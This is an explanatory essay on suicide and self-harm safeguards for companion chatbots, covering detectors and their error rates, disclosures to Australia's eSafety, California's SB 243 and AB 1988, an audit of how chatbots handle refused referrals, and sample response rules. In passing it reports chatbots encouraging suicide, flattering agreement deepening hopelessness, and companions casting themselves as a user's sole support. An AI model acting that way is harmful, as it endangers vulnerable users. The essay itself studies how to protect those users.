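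The best evidence for using both a classifier and a conversational model trained to offer crisis resources comes from Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support that has both. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The classifier, which reads the user's messages, missed 80 conversations in which clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury, but the conversational model offered crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency, and later wrote only in the code. The classifier did not flag these messages, but the conversational model interpreted them using the earlier explanation.

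Several of these researchers work for the company that makes Ash, and Ash's model was trained in an unusual way. A model trained to play a character, such as a knight, would be a much weaker backup, so a companion operator can't assume that its own model would also recover 77 of 80 cases.

### One message or the whole conversation

A detector that reads one message at a time is fast and needs little computing power, but it misses context. Saltz and Leibowicz summarise a November 2025 assessment by Common Sense Media in which chatbots missed warning signs that built up gradually, partly because they processed each message separately.

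In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that reads each new message together with everything before it. They compared its alerts with psychologists' labels of simulated conversations. The detector flagged 92% of risky conversations (its sensitivity) and left 85% of harmless ones unflagged (its specificity). For individual turns, its sensitivity was only 57%.

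These figures describe the same detector scored in two ways. They do not compare reading conversations with reading single messages. The detector found most of the conversations that contained risk, but often late. In about 21% of the unsafe conversations, it raised its first alert two or more turns after the psychologists did, and in about 8% it never raised one. Some of this lateness reflects disagreement among the psychologists about when the risk began. When more than one judged a conversation unsafe, they picked the same starting turn only 61% of the time.

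Since the exact moment of risk is uncertain, an alert should stay active for a while. If an operator assesses each message separately, its chatbot could show concern in one reply and resume the story in the next. Ash monitors its own replies more closely for up to five turns after its classifier confirms a risk.

Long conversations also give a detector more chances to be wrong. Suppose each harmless message has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm. If the errors were independent, a harmless conversation of 100 messages would have about a 9.5% chance of causing at least one false alarm. The true figure is probably lower, because a detector's mistakes tend to cluster in the same stories. Still, the problem is worse for companions than for assistants, because companion users have longer conversations.

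Signs of risk can also appear across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes research into recognising when a user who starts a new chat has expressed suicidal intent in an earlier one. A companion chatbot that remembers past conversations could do this more easily, but with some loss of privacy.

### Four kinds of detector

A keyword list is the simplest detector, and staff can see exactly why it raised an alert and correct the list in minutes. It also makes the most predictable mistakes, such as flagging a story in which a character dies and missing a user who says that everyone would be better off without them. It can also miss misspelled words and slang. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, simulated 1,800 messages in the style of real texting. More than half of the crisis messages contained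 errors of spelling, grammar or punctuation, and 8.6% used slang or masked terms such as "unalive". Staff can add new terms to the list only after they have come across them.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each text a score, and the operator chooses the score that triggers action. It handles misspellings and unlisted phrases much better than a phrase list does, but its accuracy is limited by the quality of its examples, and many available classifiers were built for general content moderation. Nelson and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation classifier caught 41.9% of their crisis messages. Those crises included neglect and psychosis, and the classifier's categories do not cover everything they tested. It caught 88.2% of a second set of messages about suicide and self-harm.

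Chai says it uses intent classification, in which a classifier judges what the user is trying to get out of the conversation. This suits fiction, because a user writing a death scene and a user seeking help to hurt themselves may use the same words for different purposes. I think it handles indirect statements badly. Someone who writes that they have become a burden to their family is showing a recognised warning sign, but they may want only company from the chatbot, so an intent classifier could reasonably label the message as conversation.

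The fourth option is to give a language model written definitions of each risk level and ask it to grade the text. Krishnan and colleagues compared this approach with moderation tools and trained classifiers on 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. A psychiatrist had graded each post on four levels of risk. Their score penalises both misses and false alarms, weights the four levels equally, and has a maximum of 1. The best prompted model scored 0.562, OpenAI's moderation tool scored at most 0.395, and classifiers trained on the posts scored between 0.39 and 0.49.

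The moderation tool often overrated severity, putting 69 of the 123 posts at the second-highest level into the highest. Two of the trained classifiers never assigned the passive ideation label, having had only about 43 examples to learn from. The best language model's mistakes were mostly one level away from the psychiatrist's grade. It cost about a dollar per thousand posts and took about half a second per post. Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model, did slightly worse. Asking the best model to reason before answering hurt its performance on long posts but improved it on short statements.

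The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions and the prompt and assigned the grades, which gave the prompted models an advantage. Reddit posts also differ from companion chats because people on a suicide forum are usually writing about themselves, while companion users may be role-playing a fictional character, such as a knight.

Operators can combine a fast classifier with a slower language model. In both Ash and the system that Areias and colleagues tested, the classifier is set to flag too many messages rather than too few, and the language model then checks each flagged message. In the latter system, the language model clears metaphor, exaggeration and accounts of past events that carry no sign of current risk. This removes many false alarms, but on a role-play service it could also clear messages from users who are talking about themselves through a character.

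### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a highly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags when few users are at risk. Suppose an operator checks 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,500 (0.15%) involve a user at risk, using a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

If one million conversations include 1,500 that show self-harm or suicide risk, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 and miss 150. It would also flag 9,985 of the 998,500 harmless conversations, so only about 12% of its 11,335 alerts would be correct. Raising specificity to 99.9% would reduce the false alarms to about 1,000, and about 57% of alerts would then be correct.

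The rate of 0.15% is only a plausible starting point. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in any one week, about 0.15% of active users write something that openly suggests they may be planning or intending suicide. The share of conversations could be quite different, since one user may have many. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent, which is a broader category. The table shows how much the result depends on the rate, with sensitivity fixed at 90%.

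| Share of conversations involving risk | Correct alerts at 99% specificity | Correct alerts at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4% | 31% |
| 0.15% | 12% | 57% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% |

The bottom row is close to what Stamatis and colleagues found in practice. They asked clinicians to read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations without seeing the automated results. Six conversations, or 1%, involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The language model the researchers used as a judge flagged all six, along with five harmless ones, so its specificity was 99.2% and about 55% of its flags were right. With the same error rates on a service where 0.15% of conversations involve risk, about 15% of its flags would be right.

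A precision of 12% may be acceptable for a mild response such as a banner. About 1% of all conversations would show an unneeded banner, and 1,350 people at risk would see one they might use. The same precision would be indefensible for a drastic response, such as contacting a relative or the police, because the operator would disturb more than seven people by mistake for each one it correctly identified. Some of those people would never mention their feelings to a chatbot again.

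A second check can narrow the gap. If it kept 90% of the true alerts and cleared 95% of the false ones, 1,215 true and about 500 false alerts would remain, and about 71% would be right. But the operator would now miss 285 people instead of 150. This is a good reason to attach the banner to the first check and keep stronger measures for cases that pass the second. (The arithmetic also assumes that the second check does not make the same mistakes as the first, which is optimistic if both misread fiction.)

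Human reviewers could serve as the second check, but at five minutes per alert, they would need about 945 hours to read the 11,335 alerts. Stamatis and colleagues first sent clinicians every conversation that the classifier had missed but their judge had flagged at least once in four runs. They later required three flags because the clinicians could not keep up.

### What four companion companies told eSafety

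In March 2026 eSafety published answers from Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI about their safeguards from July to September 2025. eSafety did not test the answers, but they remain the most detailed public account of how companion chatbot companies look for signs of self-harm.

| Company | Models with self-harm checks on users' messages | Models with self-harm checks on replies | Red-teaming |
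|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | All | All relevant models | All models in use |
| Chai | 33% checked, 22% unchecked | 22% checked, 11% unchecked | All models in use |
| Nomi | 50% checked, 50% unchecked | Accounts conflict | Some models |
| Chub AI | None | None | Some models |

Most of Chai's remaining models did tasks that eSafety did not expect to be checked, such as turning text into audio. An outside partner hosted another model and, according to Chai, checked its inputs but not its outputs. The unchecked half of Nomi's models included its proprietary model. Chub AI relied on choosing models that it believed were less likely to produce adult content, which does not detect users at risk.

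eSafety's account of Nomi's replies contradicts itself. In the main text, Nomi had no output check for self-harm on 17% of its models. In the chart caption, 17% is the share that *did* have one, leaving 83% without. The figures for pornography conflict in the same way. Nomi's percentages fit a total of six models, so the question is whether one of them lacked a check or five did, and nothing else in the report settles it.

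These percentages are also shares of models, and a company may send most of its conversations to one model. With a share of 50%, Nomi could therefore have checked nearly all of its users' messages or hardly any.

eSafety concluded that Chai, Nomi and Chub AI did not direct users to support when they detected self-harm in a message. Chai's own answers seem to conflict with this, as it described switching to a different model that provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". eSafety does not explain the discrepancy, which may have arisen because Chai was still introducing a system to refuse and redirect such messages. In eSafety's summary, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, expressed concern that most of the services did not automatically refer users to support.

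None of the four used sentiment analysis, and their reasons differed. Chai rejected it as unsuited to fiction. Nomi said that language models learn to detect distress in training, and argued that a well-trained model responds to it more intuitively. Character.AI was developing a system to detect negative emotional cues. eSafety replied that suitably trained language models can interpret context, intent and coded language. I suspect that they partly disagree about what "sentiment analysis" means. A tool that only sorts text into positive and negative would work badly on a tragedy, but the kind of tool eSafety recommends is fairly similar to the intent classifier Chai says it uses. Nomi's reason is weaker, because although Ash's model did catch what its classifier missed, its makers had trained it for that purpose and had clinicians check the results.

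Staffing limits what any of these systems can do, because Character.AI, Chai and Nomi did not have enough people to read thousands of alerts a day. Character.AI had 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors, and eSafety considered the company's safety team small for its number of users. Chai's 6.5 staff included engineers who spent at most 40% of their time on safety. Nomi had no dedicated safety staff but said its employees spent some time on safety.

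All four companies did some red-teaming (deliberately searching for inputs that make a system break its rules). Character.AI and Chai retrained their classifiers in response to what they found. Nomi held back models that failed its self-harm checks and had thousands of users try its proprietary model before release. Chub AI made no changes during the period.

Three of the companies also trained their models on users' past conversations, and each reported using classifiers to look for self-harm material when doing so. Chub AI did not train on users' conversations, but it adapted more than half of its models on other data without screening it for self-harm.

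The answers about error rates are the most disappointing. Chub AI had no figures. Nomi had once had them for some tools but no longer recorded them. Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI said its methods did not translate into a single error rate, though they included measuring precision (the share of alerts that are right) and recall (another name for sensitivity). An outsider would need the precision and recall figures to repeat the calculation above, but eSafety's report does not contain them.

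Since then, Chub AI has withdrawn from Australia, and the other three have reported improvements, including real-time redirection at Chai and better self-harm detection at Nomi.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" detection

Critics doubt that any method meets SB 243's requirement for "evidence-based" measurement of suicidal ideation. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson knows of no scalable, universally validated method for predicting, outside clinical settings, who intends to harm themselves. Researchers have tried analysing language and sending people short surveys throughout the day, but both depend on what people choose to report, and there is little agreement about which signals are predictive.

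Hanson points out that language models do well when a user states an intention outright but are inconsistent with passive ideation, when the user only hints. In one test, a user said they had been wondering about death lately, and the model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

That example matches one in *Evaluating LLMs for suicide risk detection*, which appears to describe the same pilot as *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration* (Keskin, Park and Bozkurt, 2026). The evidence is narrow because the pilot tested only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but other researchers have found the same weakness. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) reports that several models systematically struggle with indirect and ambiguous signals. Krishnan and colleagues found that passive ideation was the hardest level for every method they tried, and no method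 scored above 0.324 on it, where 1 is perfect.

I think this last result supports the critics less than it seems to. Krishnan and colleagues tested whether each method could tell passive ideation apart from other levels of risk, using posts that all came from a suicide forum. A method that mistook passive ideation for something worse was marked wrong, though on a real service it would still have triggered a referral. OpenAI's moderation tool often made this mistake, placing 21 of the 54 passive posts at the highest level. The study shows that passive ideation is hard to distinguish from other levels of risk, but it doesn't test whether detectors can pick it out from millions of ordinary chats, because it included none.

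A second reply is that Hanson asks for more than the law, which covers ideation that users express and does not require operators to predict who will attempt suicide. When a detector's result is uncertain, a chatbot could also do what clinicians do and ask a direct question based on a tested scale. The answer would be far better evidence than the original hint. However, the detector would still have to flag the hint, and some users will deny what they feel.

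The results from Ash are somewhat encouraging too, since its judge detected all six cases in the random sample. But with only six cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The conversations also came from people who had chosen a mental health app and agreed to share their data, who may speak more plainly about their feelings than someone role-playing a character.

In the meantime, operators decide for themselves what "evidence-based methods" means. Anthropic's protocol section under that heading cites in-house expertise, outside consultation, existing frameworks and good industry practice. These are sensible sources for a design, but the protocol gives no thresholds or error rates, so readers cannot tell how often the detector works.

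An operator could supply that evidence by having clinicians label a random sample of its own conversations, as Ash's makers did, with passive ideation counted separately. It would need a much larger sample, because if 0.15% of conversations involve risk, 600 of them would contain about one case on average, and finding a hundred cases would mean reading nearly 67,000 private conversations. To reduce the reading, the operator could sample heavily from conversations that the detector scores as borderline and lightly from the rest, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Clinicians would still need to read some of the lowest-scoring conversations, because those would contain the hints that the detector missed entirely.

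## Responding to a user at risk

The protocol has to specify what the chatbot and the operator do after a detector flags a message. Responses range from a single question to a call to the police. Stronger responses can better help a person in immediate danger, but they also do more harm when the detector is wrong.

### Asking about safety

The mildest response is to ask the user directly whether they are thinking of hurting themselves. Suicide prevention programmes teach members of the public to ask this question, persuade the person to accept help, and connect them with it, a routine called QPR (question, persuade, refer). One person whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested that chatbots could play this "gatekeeper" role instead of acting as emergency services. A question also disrupts little if the alarm is false. The user in the knight story can answer that they meant the castle, and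 the story can continue.

Asking users whether they are at risk does no good if the chatbot ignores the answer, and some users will not answer truthfully. Saltz and Leibowicz note that many people keep suicidal thoughts to themselves because they fear being hospitalized against their will.

California law also complicates asking users about suicide. SB 243 requires operators to report annually on their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22603*). Read literally, this would discourage a chatbot from discussing suicide at all. The legislature more likely meant responses that encourage suicide, but a cautious lawyer might still advise an operator to leave the question out.

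Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 general chatbots in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. In 72.6% of first replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, the chatbot asked about the user's safety.

### Supportive talk and the Replika survey

A chatbot can also keep talking to the user supportively. Skilled therapists acknowledge a patient's pain while gently questioning beliefs such as "I'm a burden to everyone." Some of their techniques fit fairly easily into a text chat. ChatGPT uses grounding exercises, which turn a distressed person's attention to their immediate surroundings. Another technique is safety planning, in which the person and the helper write down warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact, and ways to keep dangerous items out of reach.

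*Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, from the Jed Foundation, a US charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, asks developers to build safety planning into their chatbots. It also asks for a follow-up message one to three days after a crisis, because similar contact has reduced suicide attempts in other settings.

A chatbot offering support can deepen a user's hopelessness by agreeing too readily with what they say. Training on human ratings contributes to this problem because it favours agreeable answers. Companionship can also do harm, since a user who feels understood by a character may see less reason to confide in a person.

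Replika's founder has promoted a survey of the app's users as evidence that a companion chatbot can prevent suicide. According to 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?*, Stanford researchers sent 13 open questions to 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for at least a month. Thirty of them, about 3%, wrote without being asked about it that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

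This is weak evidence that the app prevents suicide. The researchers recruited from a list of the app's users, so they would have missed many people who had left after a bad experience, and they could not include anyone who had died. They had no comparison group, and each of the thirty was judging what would have happened without the app. The answers date from late 2021, before Replika changed considerably. 404 Media found posts from other users whose companions had encouraged suicide, though the posts don't show how often that happened.

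The survey also cannot show which part of the app helped, because Replika already sent a hotline link to users who seemed suicidal. Still, thirty people volunteered the same account, which is hard to dismiss entirely. If a protocol had ended the chat at the first mention of suicide, these users would have lost whatever they found helpful.

### Crisis referral

A crisis referral is the most common response to a user at risk, and state laws on companion chatbots require it. It is easy to provide and puts the user in touch with trained people.

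The main weakness of referring users to a crisis line is that many people do not use it. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw a crisis line while searching online about suicide called it. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be less willing to seek help. Saltz and Leibowicz point to a more effective method, the "warm handoff", in which a professional personally connects the patient with the next service. In research on adolescents with depression and anxiety, this worked significantly better than an electronic referral. A chatbot could come a little closer to it by opening a crisis text line for the user and helping them write the first message.

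Usage limits can also block referrals. Hepburn, in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, describes typing a plea for help into Claude and getting a notice that the message limit had been reached. Operators can fix this by running the risk check and the crisis banner separately from the usage limit.

Some critics think that fear of lawsuits makes referrals blunter than they should be. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, told Hepburn that the usual reply to a suicidal user amounts to "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else". He expected replies to improve once companies were willing to accept more responsibility and risk. If a user dies after talking to a chatbot for an hour, a claimant can quote the whole conversation, so companies have an incentive to make the chatbot display a hotline number and stop. SB 243 strengthens this incentive because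 it requires referrals and a count of them but does not cover what the chatbot does next.

Liability may not have had quite this effect, for two reasons. Claims like those in the Garcia case concern missing safeguards as well as harmful sentences, so saying little is not a complete defence. Also, most of the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested kept talking to users rather than sending them away. After a refusal, 14 of the 17 offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies. The worry may apply better to a small companion company, which has no clinicians to help it write more than a banner.

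### When the user refuses a referral

Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026, 150 with each chatbot. Each conversation opened with one of 15 statements that expressed a passive wish to be dead, active suicidal thoughts, or intent to act, based on the Columbia scale. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, up to ten times, saying things like "I'd rather keep talking to you". The user then talked about medieval history for ten messages, to see whether the chatbot would raise the matter again.

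Nearly all first replies (99.7%) included a referral. The chatbots then differed in how many of the user's refusals they answered with another referral before sending a reply without one. The average ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 out of 10 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped the referral after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

A chatbot can have a high count without handling the conversation well, as these five show. The first three columns give the share of replies after a refusal, and the last gives the share of conversations in which the chatbot recommended outside help again after the subject changed.

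| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked about barriers to help | Recommended help again later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 96.7% | 11.0% | 0.1% | 82.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept referring the user to someone else for help but almost never asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety every time but stopped making referrals. Its referral score of 0.01 understates its performance, because the count ends at the first reply without a referral and the model returned to the subject later in 76% of conversations.

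The chatbots urged outside help in 8,818 replies, but only 173 of those (2.0%) included a question about what might keep the user from seeking it, such as cost or a bad experience with a hotline. Gatekeeper training treats asking about these barriers as a central part of persuasion, and a developer could train a model to do it without new technology.

Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner more often presented themselves as the user's support. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers, but after the user refused once, it replied "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere" and asked about the user's safety. The correlation was strong (-0.80), but it is based on only 17 models, several from the same company, so it may partly reflect a few companies' styles.

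In all five product lines where the researchers tested two versions, the newer one persisted less. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines but changed little in the Claude and Gemini lines. The audit cannot explain the decline, but developers may have trained newer models to repeat themselves less, which most users would welcome in most conversations. An operator that switches to a newer model should test refusals again before release.

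The severity of the disclosure mattered less than the choice of chatbot. Chatbots sustained about one more refusal on average after a statement of intent than after a passive wish to be dead. They returned to the referral later in 68.4% of conversations that opened with intent, compared with 40.0% of those that opened with passive ideation.

These results do not transfer directly to companion apps. Nepal and colleagues tested the models without a system prompt, so none was playing a character, and outside any product that could add its own banner. A banner would make referrals more consistent, but an instruction to play a devoted partner would probably make the model quicker to accept the role of sole confidant. The scripted user also never explained or softened a refusal, as a real person might. But an attached companion user might well say one of the scripted lines, "you're the only one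 I can actually talk to".

### Leaving the character

A companion can respond in character or drop the role and speak plainly. Alex Cardinell, Nomi's chief executive, defended the first approach in a May 2024 interview that Hepburn recounts. He said that if a user expressed thoughts of self-harm, the companion would stay in character, avoid "corporate-speak", and work out for itself what would help. One of the interviewers, the journalist Casey Newton, called this "kind of absurd" and said that the company should intervene.

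Cardinell had a point about tone. In 2023 Replika abruptly blocked romantic role-play, and users felt betrayed when their companions rejected them out of character. Volunteer moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted crisis lines for these users. A user who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may be even more sensitive to a sudden change of tone.

Even so, Newton's argument is stronger. A model that stays in the story can treat the disclosure as part of the plot, and the user cannot tell whether the concern is real or part of the fiction. Leaving the decision to the model also prevents the operator from promising any particular response. At least one small companion service has the opposite rule. Its *Safety & Crisis Support* page says the persona will break character "if needed for genuine safety".

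An operator can have the chatbot leave the story without sounding cold. The knight could say, in a familiar, friendly tone, that the story can wait, and then ask the question plainly while the app displays the referral. The Jed Foundation suggests that a chatbot describe itself as "just a machine" and then ask, "Who are the people in your life you can talk to?" That last question is excellent, but the reminder that the chatbot is a machine, though honest, might hurt someone who has talked to the character every night for a year.

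### Pausing or ending the conversation

Stopping the chat is the most disputed response. None of the state laws sets a threshold for this, as Hanson points out, so each operator has to decide for itself.

The most detailed proposal was California's AB 1988, by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Companion Chatbots* (2026) reproduces the bill's text and its changes. The original version required a 20-minute pause if a user repeated or escalated a statement of intent to harm themselves or others. The April 2026 version required a warning after the first such statement. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot had to stop until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. During the pause, the user would see a supportive message and links to a crisis line. The Assembly passed the bill, but the Senate committee hearing set for 26 June 2026 was cancelled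 at Pellerin's request, according to GovBuddy.

The bill's findings give the reasons for pausing. People in a suicidal crisis often ruminate, going over the same painful thoughts again and again, and their intent may pass. According to the findings, crisis counselling research suggests that interrupting rumination can reduce the intensity of the emotion. A long chat with an agreeable companion could have the opposite effect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists lawsuits in which a chatbot allegedly encouraged a user's suicidal thinking for hours or months. If those allegations are true, ending the chats early would have been much safer.

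The argument against a pause is that it can abandon someone who has nobody else to talk to. Saltz and Leibowicz add that a chatbot that ends the chat and shows a crisis line number may not have given adequate support by clinical standards. The research behind the bill also comes from crisis counselling, where a counsellor who introduces a pause is usually still there afterwards. Under AB 1988, the user would wait for a stranger at the company to read the chat, which at a small company could take until morning.

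AB 1988 would also have given users attached to a chatbot a strong reason to lie about suicidal intent. If a user said they wanted to die by suicide and the chatbot responded well by asking whether they intended to act, an honest "yes" could count as the second statement and shut down the chat. The first warning would have told the user about this rule. The bill also forbade operators to describe the pause as a punishment, yet it let their policies include cancelling the account of the person in crisis.

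Much of the disagreement goes away if the operator distinguishes between two situations. If the chatbot is encouraging self-harm, the operator should stop the model at once, because every further reply may add to the danger. If the user is at risk but the chatbot is responding safely, the operator has much less reason to stop it. The operator can instead end the story, move the user to a plainer and better-tested model, and keep the crisis line on screen. The Jed Foundation seems to want something similar, since in its letter it asks for systems to "reset or pause" in high-risk situations but also criticises platforms for shutting users out.

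No study has compared pausing the conversation with continuing it for real users at risk, so choosing between them requires a judgement about which error is worse. Some general assistants already stop the conversation. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's summary of policies from February 2026, Google's Gemini app redirects the user to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation when a prompt is very likely to concern self-harm.

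### Alerting staff, relatives or the police

An operator can also involve other people. The least intrusive way is to have trained staff read the conversation. OpenAI does this when a user appears to be planning to harm others, and its reviewers may report an imminent threat to the police. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no major AI company that referred such cases to the police or connected these users directly with a human helper.

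The case for calling the police is that nobody else may be able to reach a person in time. The California committee's list includes a 26-year-old man who died in August 2025 after telling ChatGPT about the concrete steps he was taking, and nobody alerted the authorities. But a police visit can frighten or endanger the person it is meant to help, especially in minority groups that face a higher risk of police violence. Users will also disclose less if they come to expect such visits, and an operator may not know where the user is.

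Banning a user is a poor substitute for an alert. OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for posts about gun violence but did not tell the Canadian police, according to the committee. Eight months later, in February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then discovered a second account. That case involved violence towards others, but a suicidal user could open a new account just as easily, and the operator would lose what it knew about the risk.

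For children, the natural person to alert is a parent, who can stay with the child and remove dangerous items. OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to their children's and sends dangerous conversations to human reviewers, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides*. A June 2026 draft of Adam's Law, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), would have required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of detecting a substantial risk of harm, and to tell children in advance that their parents could be notified. The signed law, described earlier, words the notification duty differently.

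Parental alerts do not help a child whose account is not linked, and they can be dangerous when the parent is part of the problem. The Jed Foundation asks chatbots to help such children tell another adult. A twelve-hour delay is too long if the child intends to act that night. The advance notice is fair to the child, but it will make some children more guarded.

For adults, a trusted contact is probably the best option. The user names a friend or relative when they set up the account and agrees to the conditions for an alert. This avoids most of the problems of involving the police, and it brings in someone who knows the person. It fails when the user names nobody or has fallen out with the contact, or when the contact is asleep. China's draft rules would make operators alert a guardian or emergency contact, but a voluntary scheme would be easier to defend because so many alerts are false.

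### Pi's protocol compared with SB 243

Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) is a good example of what operators publish under SB 243. It is about a page long and covers the companion Pi. It contains a harmless citation error, citing section 22601 of California's business code, which contains only definitions, instead of section 22602, which requires operators to have a protocol.

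The protocol's first commitment is that if Pi detects content about self-harm or suicide, it will acknowledge the user's distress, encourage them to seek support, and direct them to local crisis services through a directory run by the company Throughline. This meets the law's main requirement, which is to refer users to crisis services. Local services are also more useful than an American number for a user in another country. The protocol does not explain how Pi detects such content or how clear a statement has to be to trigger this response.

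The next two commitments address the law's requirement that operators prevent self-harm content. Inflection AI runs "custom safety benchmarks" on its models but does not describe the tests or give any scores or pass marks. Pi will also "interrupt" conversations that could encourage suicide or self-harm. It is unclear whether this means changing the subject, blocking a reply or closing the chat.

Pi tells users that it is an AI in their first chat and whenever they ask. SB 243 requires such a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, so Pi's notices are probably enough. Inflection AI also states in app stores and on its platform that Pi is suitable only for adults, which goes further than the required warning that companions may not suit some minors. However, the protocol does not mention age checks or explain what happens when a user reveals that they are 15.

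Inflection AI shapes Pi's behaviour by choosing the text that the model receives ("context engineering") and by giving it examples of good responses in a crisis. These methods are reasonable, but a model can fail to follow text and examples. The company also collects user feedback and regularly assesses Pi's responses and safety metrics. SB 243 does not require the company to publish the findings, and the protocol includes none.

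The protocol states that Pi "may also temporarily pause the conversation" in some cases, but does not specify which cases, how long the pause lasts, or how the chat resumes. Inflection AI promises to update the protocol with new evidence-based methods, but does not name the method it uses now.

The protocol probably satisfies the law, which requires only "details". But it contains no response thresholds, error rates or test results, so readers cannot judge whether Pi would recognise a hint or keep helping after a refusal. An operator could provide much of this information in a few more sentences, for example by reporting the share of test conversations at each risk level in which its chatbot gave a referral.

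### What other companies have disclosed

Chai's protocol is more specific. Its *Urgent Help and Support Services* states that the company scans every user message in real time. If the system finds self-harm content, it either refuses to reply or substitutes a safer reply, and it shows a notice referring the user to crisis services. In 2025 Australia's regulator found that Chai gave no referral, while Chai said that its substitute model offered resources. Chai now promises a separate notice as well as a safer reply, so these users would receive a referral if the app works as described.

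Two details of Chai's protocol are worrying. Chai promises the notice when a user expresses self-harm "intent", whereas SB 243 also covers suicidal ideation without intent, so a user who wishes to be dead might get no referral if Chai applies its wording strictly. The chatbot also refuses to reply, so if the notice fails to appear, a person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts would get no response.

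Futurism reported that Character.AI introduced a pop-up in 2024 that directed users to a suicide hotline when they typed certain phrases. It also found characters on the service that claimed expertise in suicide prevention but behaved erratically. A pop-up does little to correct a character that poses as a counsellor. By 2025 the company also had the classifier for under-18s described earlier.

404 Media reported in 2024 that Replika sent a hotline link to users who seemed suicidal. Nomi's policy has changed more than most. According to the California committee, one of its companions told a user to kill himself in early 2025, and a company representative answered his complaint by saying that Nomi did not want to "censor" the chatbot. Later that year the company added its permanent instruction to reject encouragement of self-harm. This instruction restricts what the companion says but does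 not by itself direct users to human help.

Meta offers developers Llama Guard, a safety model with a category for suicide and self-harm, and each developer decides whether to block or show a banner. A companion company that builds on Meta's models therefore has to write its own response. xAI's acceptable use policy forbids using its chatbot, Grok, to promote harm to human life, including the user's own. Saltz and Leibowicz report that Grok's crisis referrals were inconsistent in early 2026. Grok 4.7 did much better on this point in the September audit, still recommending help after ten refusals in 91.3% of conversations.

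### Sample rules for each level of risk

The rules below combine these responses for an adult user of a role-play companion. They use the Columbia scale's five levels of ideation and add three situations that fall outside them. They are a draft for clinicians to correct, since nobody has tested this set.

| Situation | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Unclear remark, such as the knight message | Pause the story for one reply and ask what the user meant. Resume if the answer shows no risk. |
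| Self-injury without a wish to die | Leave the story. Ask whether the user needs medical care and whether they also think about suicide. Show a referral that covers self-harm. |
| Level 1: wish to be dead | Leave the story. Ask directly about thoughts of suicide, show the crisis referral, and keep talking supportively. |
| Level 2: thoughts of suicide | Do the same, and ask whether the user intends to act. Ask who could keep them company today. Keep the story closed for the rest of the session. |
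| Level 3: thoughts that include a method | Add a request to put anything dangerous out of reach, ideally with another person's help. Do not discuss the method. Send the conversation to trained staff. |
| Levels 4 and 5: intent, with or without a plan | Urge the user to contact a crisis line or emergency services now, with one-tap links. Keep the chat open. Have staff review it immediately and alert the trusted contact if the user has agreed to this. |
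| Attempt under way | Show the emergency number first, in fixed wording. Keep replies short and help the user make the call. Staff contact emergency services if they can locate the user. |

At the upper levels, staff review acts as a second check against false alarms before the operator contacts anyone else. An operator without staff at night should not promise a review. It could instead ask the user for permission to message the trusted contact straight away.

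At every level, if the user declines a referral, the chatbot should accept the answer without arguing and ask what makes it hard to seek help. It can then suggest an option that fits the reason, such as a text line for someone who dreads phone calls. If the user changes the subject, the chatbot should follow, then check on their safety and mention help again before the conversation ends. At levels 4 and 5, it should do this sooner and more than once.

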